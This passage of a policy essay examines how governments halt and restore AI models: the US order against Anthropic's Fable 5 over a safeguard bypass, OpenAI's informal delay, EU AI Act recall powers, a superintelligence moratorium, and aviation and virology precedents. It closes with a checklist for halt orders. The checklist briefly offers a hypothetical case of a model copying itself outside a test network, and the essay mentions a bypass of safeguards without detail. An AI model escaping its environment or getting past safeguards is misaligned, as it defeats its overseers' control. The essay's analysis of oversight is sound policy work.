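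Outside experts mostly supported the company on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international export-control agreement, read the research and concluded that it did not reveal a dangerous new ability. She called the restrictions "heavy handed", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. They warned that the order could weaken American defences, because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

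These experts were not entirely neutral. Anthropic had given Moussouris her copy of the research, and many of the signatories had professional reasons to want the models back. They also had no access to secret intelligence about what foreign services were planning. They had strong evidence about what the bypass added to existing tools, but only weak evidence about who might have used it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because orders sent by letter do not require such a review. If CAISI did find a serious danger, publishing even a short summary of it would have helped the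 government answer its critics.

A summary could also have explained why officials singled out Anthropic. CyberScoop reports that the order did not cover an OpenAI model with similar abilities. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the two companies differently, but nobody outside the government could judge it.

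### Who could review the order

The public learned of Lutnick's private letter from the company. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

Courts can review a halt even when the government clearly has the power to order one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department then replaced the ban with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt of court. Some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime.

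Any company with a better safety record than its rivals could object to being included in a halt to all frontier training. The government would have a good answer if the danger came from competition between companies, or if nobody could yet tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. It would have to give that reason in the order, since a judge may be reluctant to accept reasons that officials think of later.

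### How the government restored access

The government restored access in stages:

| Date | What changed | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's | Lutnick could change the list at any time |
| 30 June | The government withdrew all the controls | Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models |
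| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported bypass |

Starting with approved organisations was sensible because they needed the models most and the government knew who they were. The fix was also specific enough to test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new safeguard blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Only Anthropic has reported this. If its account is accurate, CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with the original alarm.

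Lutnick's first letter was flawed because it did not state what would end the restrictions. The two sides settled the terms in private while Anthropic was losing business, which gave officials a chance to ask for things unrelated to the bypass. The promise about future models may be useful, but it goes well beyond repairing Fable 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, and the second condition could cover almost anything.

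### OpenAI's delay and Executive Order 14,409

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though it had received no order. It had shared the partners' names with the government, and The Next Web (2026) describes approval "customer by customer". Altman complained that this was not quite the best process. OpenAI released the model publicly in early July.

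The request had no basis in Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order tells officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on this arrangement states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Another section tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage is done. Neither the order nor the voluntary White House Accord that followed in September lets an official stop a model. Perez traces the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements.

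The executive order's voluntary path seemed less voluntary after 12 June, because companies had good reason to worry about refusing to follow it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path.

An informal delay is quick, and officials can adjust it as they learn more. Without a formal order, the government did not have to publish its evidence or set an end date, and a customer who lost access would have had trouble finding a decision to challenge in court. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI systems after defined incidents.

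### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

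The Commission can first open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. Alerts from the scientific panel can also prompt the Commission to investigate. A company can challenge the final decision in the EU's courts. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model.

The Act's rules are a better basis for a halt than an export letter because they are public and apply to every provider, but they are vague about what evidence the Commission needs. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no such test for a restriction or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A careful Commission would surely want an evaluation anyway, but the law would be clearer if it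 required one for these harsher measures.

Under Article 93, the Commission could keep a model off the European market, but it could not stop an American company from training the model's successor in Texas. The Act also does not state what a company must prove to bring a recalled model back.

### When scientists and the public would have to agree

Aviation has a tested way of ending a halt. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order had no end date. The agency lifted it in November 2020 and published the repairs and other changes each aircraft needed before it could fly. This worked because engineers had found a specific fault and could check that it was gone. The Fable 5 bypass was also a specific fault whose repair could be checked. But if a government halts training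 because it fears losing control of future models, there may be no single fault to repair.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio. The prohibition would end only when there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

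The statement is too short to explain who would certify either condition. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt supports the demand and points out that rival states have agreed on treaties about nuclear and chemical weapons. Such agreements are possible, as he says, but inspectors can't verify a consensus the way they verify chemical disarmament, by counting weapons and watching people destroy them.

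An international panel could measure scientific opinion with a survey, much as the 2026 Delphi study did. It would have to decide in advance who counts as a scientist, whether company employees may vote and how much agreement is enough. It should ask whether, say, 80 per cent of qualified experts put the risk below a limit that legislators had already set. This is better than asking whether development would be "safe", since that depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

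The condition gives scientists a kind of veto. If a third of them remained unconvinced, the prohibition would stay in force even if most voters wanted to end it. Supporters can reply that medicines regulators also refuse products the public wants, and that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to build something so dangerous. However, a medicines regulator works under a law that legislators can amend, and drug companies know what trials they have to pass. The scientific community is not bound by rules like these. Its members could withhold agreement because of the evidence or because they disliked the companies, and nobody could require them to explain why.

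The question may also be trans-scientific, meaning that it can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer it. In that case, honest scientists might never reach a consensus, and the prohibition would become permanent. Some people would welcome a permanent prohibition, but a legislature that intends one should say so and let voters judge the decision.

Public support is easier to certify within one country, where the legislature could vote after hearing from a citizens' panel. An international agreement could require several legislatures to approve, but each additional legislature would make the prohibition harder to lift.

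A legislature could keep most of what the signatories want without giving scientists the final word. It could require the panel to report every year on whether the expert condition had been met. If the panel advised against lifting the prohibition, the legislature could still lift it, but only by a two-thirds vote and with published reasons. Scientists would then strongly influence the decision, and elected politicians would be responsible for it.

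### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already paused and resumed a dangerous kind of research. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue.

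The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, how to assess the risks and benefits of the research and what policy should follow. To inform the board, a consulting firm estimated the risks, an ethicist examined the values involved, and the National Academies hosted two public meetings. In May 2016 the board advised that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight, and that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify the risk.

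Officials took another 19 months to act on this advice. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a system in which a committee reviewed the riskiest proposals before the government funded them, and the pause ended. Virologists still disagreed about whether the work was worth its dangers, but the government did not need them to agree because it had replaced the general halt with decisions about individual projects.

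Under the new system, the committee reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics complained that it worked in secret. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not clearly defined which proposals should go to the committee. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a replacement policy within 120 days, but none had been issued by the deadline.

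The most useful idea for AI is to replace a general halt with permits for particular training runs once the government knows what to ask of applicants. But the first pause in virology lasted more than three years, which is longer than any country's lead in AI is likely to last. The government could also make virologists stop because it was paying for their experiments. A company that trains models with its investors' money would stop only if the law required it or it agreed to.

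The committee's difficulties after 2017 are also a warning. If officials cannot say clearly which training runs need a permit, companies will decide for themselves, and the review may miss runs it was meant to cover.

### A checklist for a halt order

An official who drafts a halt should expect a judge, a legislative committee or an inquiry to read it later, perhaps after the danger has turned out to be smaller than it seemed. They will find the order easier to defend if it does the following:

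1. **Names the legal power and the official who is using it.** If the power comes from a law written for another purpose, the order should explain why it applies.
2. **Defines what must stop and what may continue.** It should deal separately with training, use inside the company, public access and safety research. Engineers should confirm beforehand that the company can do exactly this.
3. **States the harm and the evidence.** For example: "In 6 of 50 trials, the model copied itself to a computer outside the test network." Judges or legislators with security clearance should see whatever officials cannot publish.
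4. **Keeps the estimate of risk apart from the limit.** Reviewers can then tell whether the experts were wrong about the danger or politicians set the limit too low.
5. **Records who assessed the evidence.** This includes their interests, any disagreements and what the company said in reply.
6. **Treats similar models alike.** If a rival's model has the same abilities and remains available, the order should explain why.
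7. **Lists the milder measures that officials considered.** They might have restricted one function, or limited access to approved customers. The order should also estimate what the halt will cost, including the cost to people who use the model for defence.
8. **Expires.** An emergency order might last 30 days, with renewal only on fresh evidence. A halt of six months or more should need a vote in the legislature.
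9. **Says what will end it.** The order should name the test, the people who will run it and the official who will certify the result. If nobody can yet describe a test, it should give a date by which experts must propose one.
10. **Allows a quick appeal to someone other than the official who issued it.** Customers who lose access should be able to appeal as well as the company.
11. **Preserves the evidence.** The company should keep the model's weights and logs, so that investigators can find out whether the danger was real.
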